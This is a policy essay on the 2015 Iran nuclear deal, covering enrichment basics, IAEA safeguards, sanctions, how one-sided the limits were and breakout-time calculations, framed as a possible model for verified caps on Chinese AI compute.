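# The 2015 Iran Nuclear Deal as Verified One-Sided Limits Traded for Sanctions Relief, and What It Suggests for Chinese Compute Caps

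## Background: Iran's nuclear programme, the sanctions and the agreement of July 2015

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), better known as the Iran nuclear deal, in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union also taking part. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection of it. In return, the other parties agreed to lift the sanctions that they and the United Nations had imposed over the programme. The limits took effect in January 2016. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. The agreement is now "effectively no longer in force", according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

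### How centrifuges enrich uranium

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the same element with fewer neutrons) that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising that share. Nearly all commercial reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), while weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent is called low-enriched, and uranium above that level is called highly enriched.

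The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by only about one per cent. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge, a cylinder whose rotor spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas so little that engineers link hundreds or thousands of them into a cascade, in which each machine sends its enriched gas forward to the next and its depleted gas back to the one before. The same centrifuges can be used to make reactor fuel or weapons material, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology* explains that the two kinds of cascade differ in how engineers connect the machines.

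The arithmetic makes the overlap worse than it sounds. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, starts from the amount of uranium a plant must feed in (F) for each kilogram of product (P):

F/P = (x_p − x_t) / (x_f − x_t)

Here x_p, x_f and x_t are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the waste. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3 per cent uranium-235 left in the waste, a kilogram of 5 per cent reactor fuel takes 11.75 kg of feed, and a kilogram of 93 per cent bomb material takes 232 kg. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The kilogram of fuel requires about 7.3 SWU and the kilogram of bomb material about 202.

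A government that starts instead with a stock of 5 per cent fuel needs 19.7 kg of it and only 58 more SWU to produce a kilogram of bomb material. Making that fuel took about 144 SWU, so 71 per cent of the work has been done by the time the uranium reaches a level that is ordinary for power-reactor fuel. This is because enrichment is mostly a matter of removing uranium-238, and most of it is removed early. Of the original 232 kg of uranium, fewer than 20 kg are left to process at 5 per cent.

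Reactors also need far more enrichment than bombs do. A large power reactor uses about 20,000 kg of fuel enriched to 5 per cent each year, which takes 146,000 SWU to produce. Holdren estimates that a simple gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, needs about 50 kg of highly enriched uranium and 10,000 SWU. A more efficient implosion bomb, which compresses its core with explosives, needs about half that. On those figures, a plant just big enough to supply one reactor could instead produce the uranium for about 15 gun-type or 30 implosion bombs a year. A country can therefore build an enrichment plant that is too small for its declared civilian purpose but more than large enough for weapons.

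Iran was in roughly that position. Its government has always said its programme is for making reactor fuel, but Russia supplies the fuel for Bushehr, the country's only power reactor. Even at its peak in 2025, Iran's enrichment capacity was less than Bushehr needs, at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year by the estimates Holdren uses. Holdren thinks Iran most likely wanted the option of building a weapon, insurance in case Russia cut off the fuel, and a first step towards fuelling later reactors itself.

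A bomb can also be made from plutonium, which forms in the fuel of a working reactor. Iran was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak whose spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. Extracting it requires a reprocessing plant, and the Congressional Research Service knows of no evidence that Iran has ever had one. The negotiators dealt with Arak too, but most of the argument was about enrichment.

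### The treaty and the inspectors

Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 in 1970 and was therefore already bound by it when the dispute began. The treaty allows states that had made and exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 to keep their weapons, though they undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to make or acquire such weapons (Article II) and to accept inspection of all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities (Article III). Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided they comply with the earlier articles. The text, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, does not mention enrichment, and Iran and the United States later interpreted this omission differently.

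The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, carries out the inspections. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which Iran concluded in 1974, a government declares all its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then check the declaration. They audit the operators' books, measure the material, take samples, and leave tamper-proof seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. This system works well for detecting the secret removal of material from a declared plant, but much less well for detecting an undeclared plant, because in practice these agreements give inspectors access to, and information about, only declared places.

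The Additional Protocol, a voluntary further agreement, is meant to narrow that gap. A state that adopts it gives the IAEA information on every part of its nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste sites, and lets inspectors in at short notice, usually 24 hours but as little as two for a building on a site they are already visiting. Inspectors may also take environmental samples outside declared locations, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards. In 2024, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force and 137 of those also had the protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

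If the inspectors find a problem, the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, decides what to do and can report the country to the UN Security Council. There is no agreed definition of non-compliance, so the Board's verdict is partly political.

### Disclosure and sanctions, 2002 to 2012

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, described two secret nuclear sites under construction, at Natanz and Arak, at a press conference in Washington. The US government had reportedly briefed the IAEA on Iran's hidden activities almost three months earlier (Gerami and Goldschmidt, 2012, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*). But publicity changed the politics, and in February 2003 the agency's Director General visited Natanz. Iran showed him a pilot enrichment plant close to completion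 and a commercial-scale plant designed for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

Iran's secret construction of Natanz was not clearly a legal violation, though people often describe it as one. Under its arrangements with the IAEA at the time, Iran had to submit a new plant's design only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it, and Natanz had not yet received any. The breaches listed in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) concern a shipment of 1,800 kg of natural uranium compounds that Iran had imported in 1991 and never reported, and the undeclared places where it had stored and processed them. During the February visit, Iran agreed to give notice of future plants as soon as it decided to build them.

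For the next two years, Iran and three European governments, France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3), tried to settle the matter between themselves. In October 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and to sign the Additional Protocol. It signed that December and applied the protocol without ratifying it. Iran agreed to a more detailed suspension in November 2004. In August 2005, under its newly elected president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, it restarted the plant that turns uranium ore concentrate into gas for centrifuges. The Board found Iran in non-compliance that September and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, after which Iran stopped applying the protocol.

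A suspicion that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons themselves underlay all this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), US intelligence has assessed that Iran had a nuclear weapons programme, which it halted in late 2003, and that the aim was to build an implosion device for the Shahab-3 missile. Iran denied ever doing such work and disputed the authenticity of some of the evidence.

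Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council adopted six resolutions requiring Iran to suspend enrichment, stop building the Arak reactor and ratify the Additional Protocol. Several also imposed sanctions, restricting nuclear-related trade and freezing the assets of named people and firms. Iran ignored most of the demands. In September 2009 it admitted to building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, and early in 2010 it began enriching to 20 per cent.

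Sanctions by the United States and the EU did more economic damage. The United States already banned most of its own trade with Iran, so it turned to secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies and banks for dealing with a sanctioned country. In its defence budget law for fiscal year 2012, Congress applied these to transactions with Iran's central bank, and foreign banks that handled them risked losing access to the American financial system. The EU, which had been buying about 20 per cent of Iran's oil exports, decided on an oil embargo in January 2012 and brought it fully into force on 1 July (Congressional Research Service, 2012).

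Oil provided about 70 per cent of the Iranian government's revenue. Oil exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.25 million by the end of 2012. Iran also had trouble spending what it did earn, because it had only limited use of about $120 billion held abroad (Congressional Research Service, *Iran Sanctions*, 2019).

It is hard to say whether this pressure produced the deal. After Iran's exports had clearly fallen, Congressional Research Service analysts noted that the sanctions had still not achieved their main aim, though key Iranian leaders were by then considering a compromise. Two years later, Katzman (2015) wrote in *Iran Sanctions* only that the sanctions had "arguably contributed" to Iran's acceptance of limits. By 2013, however, the six powers wanted to stop Iran's expanding enrichment programme, and Iran badly wanted their sanctions lifted.

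### The interim freeze and the agreement of July 2015

The negotiators first sought a small agreement, to gain time for a full settlement. Richard Nephew, one of the Americans in the talks, recalls in a 2026 analysis for the Washington Institute that both delegations saw early on that they could not get through every issue, even if they discussed only the nuclear programme and the sanctions, and that spoilers or bad luck might wreck a long negotiation. Iran and the six powers reached the smaller agreement, the Joint Plan of Action (JPOA), in Geneva on 24 November 2013. It ran for six months and could be renewed by mutual consent.

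For that period Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent, install more centrifuges, open new enrichment sites or bring the Arak reactor into operation. It also agreed to dilute part of its 20 per cent enriched uranium and convert the rest into oxide for research-reactor fuel. Inspectors gained daily access to Natanz and Fordow. In return, according to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the Joint Plan of Action*, the powers stopped trying to reduce Iran's oil sales further, suspended sanctions on petrochemicals, precious metals and the car industry, and promised no new nuclear-related sanctions. They also released an agreed amount of Iran's oil money held abroad, which Nephew puts at $700 million a month. The main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place and Iran kept its centrifuges, so each side kept most of its bargaining power.

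The freeze began on 20 January 2014, after the parties had worked out the practical details. They extended it twice as the talks overran, and it remained in effect until the final agreement replaced it.

The parties reached that agreement, the JCPOA, on 14 July 2015. Its text, available from the United States Institute of Peace as *The Final Deal* (2015), describes both sides' commitments as "voluntary measures". Iran would cap its centrifuges, its enrichment level and its stock of enriched uranium for fixed periods, rebuild the Arak reactor to a design that yields no weapons-grade plutonium, and resume applying the Additional Protocol. The UN and the EU would end their nuclear-related sanctions, and the United States would stop applying its own. A Joint Commission of all the parties would oversee the agreement, and the IAEA would carry out inspections.

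The parties then phased the deal in. Iran had to act first, and the relief from sanctions followed once the IAEA had confirmed its steps:

- **20 July 2015.** The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the agreement. It also provided for the earlier resolutions to lapse, but only once the IAEA had reported that Iran had carried out a specified list of steps.
- **18 October 2015, Adoption Day.** Ninety days after the resolution, the parties began their preparations. The US Congress had by then let its deadline for a resolution of disapproval pass, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2018) records. Iran set about taking out centrifuges, reducing its uranium stock and disabling the core of the Arak reactor.
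- **16 January 2016, Implementation Day.** The IAEA certified that Iran had taken the required steps, and its report triggered the relief from UN, EU and US sanctions. The clock on most of Iran's limits started the same day, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*.

In between, the IAEA closed its inquiry into Iran's past weapons work. The Director General delivered a final assessment on 2 December 2015, and the Board ended its consideration of the matter on 15 December.

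### Why people compare the deal with AI chips

In principle, the United States could make a similar bargain with China over artificial intelligence (AI), easing export controls in exchange for a verified ceiling on China's computing power, or compute, much as it eased sanctions in exchange for a ceiling on Iran's enrichment. Developers use compute to train and run AI models, and measure it in chips or in arithmetical operations (FLOP). Most of it comes from AI chips, processors that carry out vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel and, like centrifuges, have both civilian and military uses. Export controls forbid sellers to ship listed goods or technology to certain destinations without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, though the terms have changed several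 times. The idea of a similar bargain is an inference by analogy, and both the JCPOA and Resolution 2231 include a clause stating that the Iran deal sets no precedent for any other state.

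## In what sense the deal was one-sided

A limit is one-sided if it caps an activity for one party and leaves the others free to do as much of it as they like. The JCPOA's limits fit this definition because, of the eight parties, only Iran accepted a ceiling on its own enrichment. The test is whether the agreement sets a maximum for each party on a given activity, regardless of who benefits from the deal.

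Most people who have called the deal one-sided meant that one side got the better of it, not that only one side accepted limits. Announcing the American withdrawal in *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, Trump (2018) called it "a horrible, one-sided deal". The White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump is Ending United States Participation* (2018), opens with his verdict that it was among the "most one-sided transactions" in American history. He objected that Iran had received billions of dollars in exchange for very weak limits. He saw the United States as the loser, even though it had accepted no nuclear limits. Strictly, a bargain is one-sided only if one party gains nothing from it. A bargain that limits only one party can still suit everyone, or even favour the party under the limit.

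The deal also differed from a mutual cap at unequal levels, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. That treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed Britain or the United States, but it limited all three navies. The deal was not a unilateral pledge either, in which a government restrains itself and asks for nothing back. Iran made its restraint conditional on sanctions relief from the start. The text published by USIP twice records Iran's statement that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, "in whole or in part".

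### What each party had to do

Mallard's *Lessons from the JCPOA for the ME WMDFZ* calls the exchange of nuclear restrictions for sanctions relief a "simple bargain". Paragraphs 1 to 17 of the agreement's main text contain Iran's duties, and paragraphs 18 to 33 contain mostly those of everyone else.

| Who | Had to do | Had to refrain from | Limit on own nuclear activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Remove centrifuges, shrink its uranium stock, rebuild Arak, convert Fordow, apply the Additional Protocol, buy nuclear goods only through an approved channel | Enriching above a set level or outside Natanz, reprocessing spent fuel, making uranium metal, work useful for designing a bomb | Yes |
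| United States | Stop applying its nuclear-related sanctions, allow sales of airliners and imports of Iranian carpets and food, later ask Congress to end the sanctions laws | Reimposing those sanctions or adding new nuclear-related ones (a promise by the administration only) | None |
| EU, France, Germany, United Kingdom | End the EU's nuclear-related economic sanctions, later its remaining proliferation sanctions, and consider export credits | Reimposing them or adding new nuclear-related ones | None |
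| China and Russia | Join in civil nuclear projects and in reviewing Iran's nuclear purchases | Putting discriminatory rules in the place of lifted sanctions | None |
| UN Security Council (not a party) | End seven earlier resolutions, close the Iranian file after ten years | Adding new nuclear-related sanctions | Not applicable |

China and Russia had the least to do, since the only national or regional sanctions listed for lifting were American and European. Germany's position is the most telling because, like Iran, it belongs to the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons and has a large enrichment plant, at Gronau, yet the deal put no limits on its centrifuges. The deal therefore restricted the one country whose programme the others distrusted, rather than every party without nuclear weapons.

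The two sides also made different kinds of concessions. Iran's were largely physical. Its engineers pulled out centrifuges and pipework, shipped uranium abroad and filled the openings of the Arak reactor vessel with concrete. The other governments' concessions were legal and administrative. The EU repealed regulations, the US president signed waivers, and officials removed names from blacklists. No common unit connects a number of centrifuges to access to a bank messaging network, so the negotiators could not settle on a ratio like the one in the 1922 naval treaty. They had to bargain over how much sanctions relief to exchange for Iran's limits. The sanctions relief was also easier to reverse, because a president can cancel a waiver with a signature, whereas reinstalling centrifuges takes time and inspectors can watch it happen.

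Tehran and Washington have since tried exchanging matching commitments, though not on enrichment. The two presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026, which FDD's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) discusses. In the passage quoted by the International Law and Security Forum, each side commits not to start a war against the other. The JCPOA's nuclear provisions contain no such matching duties.

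### The clauses that softened the inequality

The drafters tried to make the arrangement look less like a punishment imposed on Iran. The text describes both sides' commitments as "voluntary measures". The law professor Dan Joyner, writing in Arms Control Law's *Much, Much More on the JCPOA* (2015), took the word "voluntary" as proof that the JCPOA was not a treaty but a set of political commitments, which needed no vote in any legislature and changed neither Iran's legal obligations nor the IAEA's legal powers. The wording also helped Iran present the limits as its own choice. Paragraph 1 describes them as part of "Iran's long term plan", and under Annex I Iran would keep to "voluntary commitments" in a plan that it would write itself and submit to the IAEA.

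The Algemeiner's *Under Nuclear Deal, Iran’s Obligations Are Voluntary* concluded that the six powers had no right to insist on any of Iran's measures, and Business Insider's *The nuclear deal leaves a lot up to Iran* objected that the wording gave Tehran a say over its own obligations. The first objection is roughly correct as a point of law, but sanctions relief was a "voluntary measure" too, so Iran had no more right to insist on that. A voluntary measure could still have legal effect. Joyner pointed out that once Iran formally declared it was applying the Additional Protocol provisionally, the protocol would legally bind it until it withdrew the declaration.

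The no-precedent clause applies to rights and duties under the NPT as well as to other states. The UN Security Council adopted it as its own binding decision, which would stay in force even if the old sanctions came back. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Iran Deal’s Building Blocks of a Better Nuclear Order* (2016), Russia and other countries had insisted that the deal not be a general model. A state with nuclear ambitions could cite the clause to refuse Iranian-style limits, and the United States could cite it to deny that Iran's enrichment entitled anyone else to enrich.

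The no-precedent clause sits awkwardly beside paragraph iv of the preamble, which promises that after successful implementation Iran's programme will be treated "in the same manner" as that of any other state without nuclear weapons. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal* called it a striking inconsistency that Iran would be like every other member of the NPT, yet its treatment would imply nothing for them. The Center read the two clauses as a tacit admission that Iran was getting permission to enrich although the parties did not agree that it had a right to. It expected countries such as the United Arab Emirates to ask for the same permission. The National Interest's *How the Iran Deal Erodes the Nonproliferation Treaty* predicted that the no-precedent clause would prove "no more than a pious hope". Perkovich (2016) reported in *Looking Back* that South Korea did soon cite Iran's enrichment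 when it sought American consent to its own fuel-cycle work. But he did not expect many imitators, since South Korea was the only other country he could find with both the interest and the ability.

The Carnegie Endowment proposed a different precedent, under which any state newly starting to enrich uranium would accept a low enrichment ceiling, a small stockpile and frequent inspection. It saw no functional reason why such a state could not. If governments had taken that advice, Iran would have shared its limits with other countries without nuclear weapons, but the powers' own programmes would still have been uncapped.

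The promise of equal treatment made the inequality temporary, at least for enrichment, but it offered Iran parity with Germany or Japan, not with the United States. Joyner counted this future "normal" status among Iran's main gains. *Parsing the Iran Deal* (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015) listed the same prospect among the risks: after ten to fifteen years, Iran could expand its enrichment with no restriction on technology, level or location, and with better machines than before. The ban on certain activities useful for designing a bomb, such as simulating a nuclear explosion on a computer, has no end date, so that extra burden on Iran was meant to last.

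Finally, the powers offered Iran help in Annex III, which lists cooperation on light-water reactors, fuel, medical isotopes, reactor safety, fusion and neutrino astronomy. Most of the wording is noncommittal. The powers "are prepared to" cooperate, or will do so "as appropriate", on projects that the participants would have to agree on later. This compensation was much vaguer than the schedule for lifting sanctions.

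### Duties that test the definition

The Arak reactor is the hardest case for calling the deal one-sided, because there the other parties took on nuclear duties, not only ones in banking and trade. In return for Iran giving up the original design, the powers agreed to form a working group, help design the replacement, support the supply of equipment and have the first load of fuel made abroad. These were real obligations, since the Joint Commission was to aim to review the final design within three months, and Iran could start a formal dispute if it missed that date. The Security Council also exempted supplies for the project from the older sanctions, and the exemption would still apply if those sanctions returned.

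The powers' obligations at Arak were to help alter Iran's reactor, and none of them had to alter a reactor at home. Iran remained the owner and project manager, and under Annex III it also had the main responsibility for paying. The powers' engineering help blurs the contrast between physical limits and legal permissions, but the limit still applied only to Iran. The powers also undertook to supply fuel material for Tehran's research reactor, in batches of about 5 kg, if Iran could not find a commercial seller, and this did not make the limits mutual either.

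The procurement channel restricted other states, but only in their sales to Iran. For up to ten years, every state without exception needed the Security Council's approval before selling Iran most kinds of nuclear equipment. This limited what a Chinese or German exporter could do, but China could still build as many centrifuges as it liked for its own use.

The parties were unequal in nuclear weapons long before 2015, because the NPT allowed five of the six powers to keep them and forbade them to Iran. In that respect the deal merely recorded an existing inequality. The same was not true of enrichment, at least until 2006. Arbatov and Sazhin (2016), in *The Nuclear Deal With Iran*, point out that the treaty does not limit a member's enrichment capacity, its stockpile of material or the level to which it enriches. On their reading, the JCPOA went well beyond the NPT. It created an inequality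 in enrichment between Iran and, say, Germany that the treaty does not contain.

The Security Council's earlier resolutions complicate this, because they demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, which amounts to a one-sided limit of zero. The JCPOA replaced that with a positive limit, so it was stricter on Iran than the Non-Proliferation Treaty but looser than the resolutions. It still required Iran to cut back, because Iran had been running thousands of centrifuges in defiance of the Council.

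### Who gave up too much

That choice of starting point explains most of the disagreement over whether the deal was fair. Iranian officials started from the NPT, under which they claimed the same right to enrich as anyone else. Measured from there, Iran gave up a great deal. Perkovich estimates that sanctions had cost it hundreds of billions of dollars in lost revenue and trade, and it then accepted closer monitoring than other states. Iranians could also point to India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, built nuclear weapons and were treated more leniently. HuffPost's *Iran Cannot Manufacture Nuclear Bombs After the “Nuclear Deal” Expires* starts similarly, from the years before the sanctions, and argues that Iran merely got its own money back and returned to its position before 2006. That holds for the sanctions but not for the nuclear programme, since Iran came out with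 thousands of centrifuges that it had not been running in 2006, and with limits on them.

Those who think the powers gave too much use other baselines, which differ among themselves. Some use the Security Council's demand that Iran suspend enrichment. The National Interest (2016), for example, complained that Tehran had negotiated away long-agreed principles on enrichment. Jonas (2019), a former general counsel of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, compared the deal with the Obama administration's own initial red lines and found that it crossed several. He thought that negotiating was proper and the red lines were right, but that accepting the outcome was unjustified. Opening demands are a severe standard, since negotiators usually ask for more than they expect to get. Trump compared the deal with a better one that he believed the United States could have had, because it gave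 up the sanctions at the moment of "maximum leverage". His baseline also went beyond the nuclear program, since he faulted the deal for leaving out Iran's missiles and allied militias.

Perkovich sorts these positions into two frames. The first treats the dispute as a matter of compliance, in which Iran had broken the rules and should not be rewarded for stopping. The second treats it as a fair bargain between equals, in which both sides must give something. He accepts that compliance was central to the dispute, and he thinks Iran got more than the NPT arguably entitled it to. But the compliance frame requires someone to enforce the rules, and the governments that would have had to fight Iran did not want to. He argues that once they had ruled out force, bargaining was the only way to get verifiable limits.

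Neither complaint shows that one party gained nothing. The right comparison for that is with no agreement at all, and Joyner thought both sides were better off with the deal, because Iran kept its enrichment and gained a path out of sanctions, while the West got lower tension and an Iran that stayed in the NPT. Trump's objection is harder to answer, because it depends on whether longer sanctions would have made Iran accept tighter limits or only given it time to install more centrifuges.

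## How large the limits were, how breakout time set them, and when they expired

American negotiators judged the limits by one figure, breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it had decided to. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that they were instructed to raise that time from weeks to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. Several combinations of limits would have achieved this, because breakout time depends on the number of centrifuges, their quality and the stock of partly enriched uranium. The two sides could therefore trade a looser limit on one for a tighter limit on another.

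### The limits

Annex I of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) gives the size and duration of each limit. The table compares the main limits with what Iran had before the deal. Most of the pre-deal figures come from *Uranium*, a chapter in a Harvard Belfer Center guide to the deal.

| Item | Iran's position, 2013 to 2015 | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges installed | About 19,500, including 1,008 of the newer IR-2m type | 6,104, all first-generation IR-1s | 10 years |
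| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 9,900 | 5,060 | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | Nearly 20 per cent until January 2014, then 5 per cent | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg, nearly all low-enriched | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Places for enrichment | Natanz and Fordow | Natanz only | 15 years |
| Fordow | About 3,000 centrifuges, 700 of them enriching | 1,044 centrifuges and no uranium | 15 years |
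| Research on newer centrifuges | Test cascades of 164 machines | Single machines and small cascades, with no enriched uranium kept | 10 years, loosening after 8½ |
| Arak reactor | Unfinished, designed for natural uranium fuel | New design of at most 20 megawatts (thermal), with no weapons-grade plutonium in normal operation | Spent fuel leaves Iran for the reactor's lifetime |
| Other routes to plutonium | No known reprocessing plant | No reprocessing and no more heavy-water reactors | 15 years |

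Iran stored more than 13,000 centrifuges in a hall at Natanz under IAEA monitoring and could remove them only to replace broken ones. It could build new IR-1s only if this reserve fell to 500. The 300 kg stockpile limit counted the weight of uranium hexafluoride gas, including the fluorine, so it allowed about 203 kg of uranium. Iran had to dilute any excess or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. Finished reactor fuel from abroad did not count, and the Joint Commission could exempt Iranian-made fuel that was hard to turn back into gas. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) warned that such exemptions could become substantial.

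Iran could continue to test four newer types of centrifuge with uranium. For the two most advanced, the IR-6 and IR-8, it had to weld the pipework so that the enriched and depleted streams recombined. Its engineers could still measure how well a machine worked, but the recombined uranium was no more enriched than the uranium they had fed in.

The limits at Arak were meant to remove the plutonium route almost entirely. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, written by a former US official during the talks, estimates that the original reactor would have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year.

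### Working back from one year

The parties agreed on a framework in Lausanne in April 2015. In the White House fact sheet on it, *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the US government put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and promised to extend it to at least a year. Experts from the Department of Energy's laboratories had evaluated technical proposals for the American delegation, according to an official statement published by USIP. The basic calculation is simple enough to repeat.

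It counts enrichment effort in SWU, a measure that Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, trace to the physicist Paul Dirac. He gave every batch of uranium a "value" that depends on its mass and its share of uranium-235. The work a plant does is the value of the product and the waste minus the value of the feed:

SWU = P·V(x_p) + W·V(x_t) − F·V(x_f)

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each.

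Suppose Iran wants 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, starts with natural uranium (0.711 per cent) and leaves 0.3 per cent in the waste. Each kilogram of product takes (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kg of feed and leaves 217.25 kg of waste. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The work per kilogram is therefore:

1.76 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

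For 25 kg that comes to about 4,820 SWU. An IR-1 does roughly 0.9 SWU a year, so 5,060 of them do 4,554 a year. They would therefore need 1.06 years, or just under 13 months.

The permitted stockpile shortens the breakout time. If Iran fed in the whole 300 kg of gas at 3.67 per cent, it would get 7.6 kg of bomb material using only 526 SWU. Making the other 17.4 kg from natural uranium would take another 3,353 SWU. The total falls to about 3,880 SWU, and the breakout time to just over ten months.

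The same method shows what would have happened if the negotiators had capped the centrifuges but not the uranium stockpile. In each case below, Iran uses 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges to make 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, and the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

| Starting material | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 4,820 SWU | 12.7 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67 per cent, then natural uranium | 3,880 SWU | 10.2 months |
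| As much 3.67 per cent gas as it needs (about 980 kg) | 1,725 SWU | 4.5 months |
| As much near-20 per cent gas as it needs (about 170 kg) | 467 SWU | 1.2 months |

Iran had about ten times the low-enriched uranium required for the third case. In November 2013 it also had 196 kg of gas enriched to nearly 20 per cent, enough for the fourth, but it had diluted or converted all of that by 2015. With the larger stock of low-enriched uranium, the cap of 5,060 working centrifuges would have achieved fairly little by itself. Halving the number of working centrifuges roughly doubles breakout time, and cutting the stock to 300 kg more than doubles it again. The cap on enrichment level prevents Iran from filling that small stock with material that is nearly ready for a bomb.

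The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* found the same pattern with other inputs. It assumed weaker centrifuges (0.79 SWU a year) and a smaller bomb, with 16 kg of uranium in the finished core. On those figures, 5,060 centrifuges would need 12 months starting from natural uranium, but 2.9 months starting from plenty of low-enriched uranium gas.

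### Why the official figure was a year

The ten months in the example is less than the year the White House promised, mostly because the calculation uses 25 kg of 90 per cent uranium as a bomb's worth, as many descriptions of the deal do. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is 25 kg of uranium-235, which is the amount in 27.8 kg of 90 per cent uranium. Using 27.8 kg raises the result to 11.6 months.

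According to *Uranium*, the official estimate also assumed that Iran would leave its cascades connected as they were for making reactor fuel, an inefficient arrangement for producing weapons-grade uranium. That assumption lengthens the breakout time, while assuming a more productive centrifuge shortens it. At 1 SWU per centrifuge a year, which the Brookings analysis treated as a reasonable average, the 11.6-month figure falls to about 10.5 months. "About a year" is a fair summary of these figures, but it leaves little margin.

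The most disputed assumption was that the stored centrifuges would stay in storage. The political scientist Alan Kuperman called it "laughable" to suppose that Iran would break out with 5,060 machines and leave some 14,000 others idle. The Institute for Science and International Security also thought Iran would probably use its stored IR-2m machines, and estimated that this would cut breakout time from 12 months to seven. Iran had only about a thousand IR-2ms, but each produced about 3.7 SWU a year in a cascade, so together they could do the work of some 4,100 IR-1s.

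Brookings agreed with Kuperman that Iran would want to use its spare centrifuges, but replied that installing, balancing and starting thousands of them takes a long time, and that careless work breaks them. At its fastest, Iran had installed about 5,000 in one year and 6,000 in the next. Inspectors would notice the work at once. The Belfer Center's *Policy Briefs* reported that Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, claimed in 2016 that Iran could restore its old capacity within 45 days. Iran's past pace makes his claim doubtful, although reinstalling finished machines should be quicker than building and installing new ones.

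Kuperman wanted the spare IR-1 centrifuges destroyed. The Brookings author thought this would be a serious mistake, because Iran would then have demanded a production line to replace machines that wear out, and a permitted line would have made it easier to hide illicit production.

### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time measures only how long Iran would have needed to produce enough highly enriched uranium gas for one bomb, so it overstates how close Iran was to having usable nuclear weapons. Engineers would still have had to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble it with the explosives and fit the device to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that this work would take several months or longer, and notes that it would be easier to hide than enrichment. One bomb would also be of little use, because a government that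 rushed to build a single untested weapon would invite an attack before it had a second. Waiting for several would require several times the uranium.

Secret plants are a more serious omission. US intelligence thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would more likely use undeclared sites than openly use its declared ones. Defense One points out that enriching only in secret would take much longer, because Iran would be without most of its machines and material. But the year of warning was supposed to begin when inspectors saw Iran break the rules, so if they saw nothing, the limit on machines at Natanz gave no warning. To detect secret plants, the negotiators relied on inspection, including surveillance of centrifuge parts and uranium ore.

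Breakout time is also calculated from the centrifuges Iran has on a given day, and Iran was developing better ones. The Institute for Science and International Security expected an IR-6 to do about 6.5 SWU a year in a full cascade. About 700 of those could replace all 5,060 IR-1s, and a plant of that size would be much easier to conceal. The research limits slowed this work but did not stop it. On the Institute's reading, the deal did not prevent Iran from trying to spin its IR-4s faster during the first ten years, which would have raised their output without exceeding the permitted number of machines.

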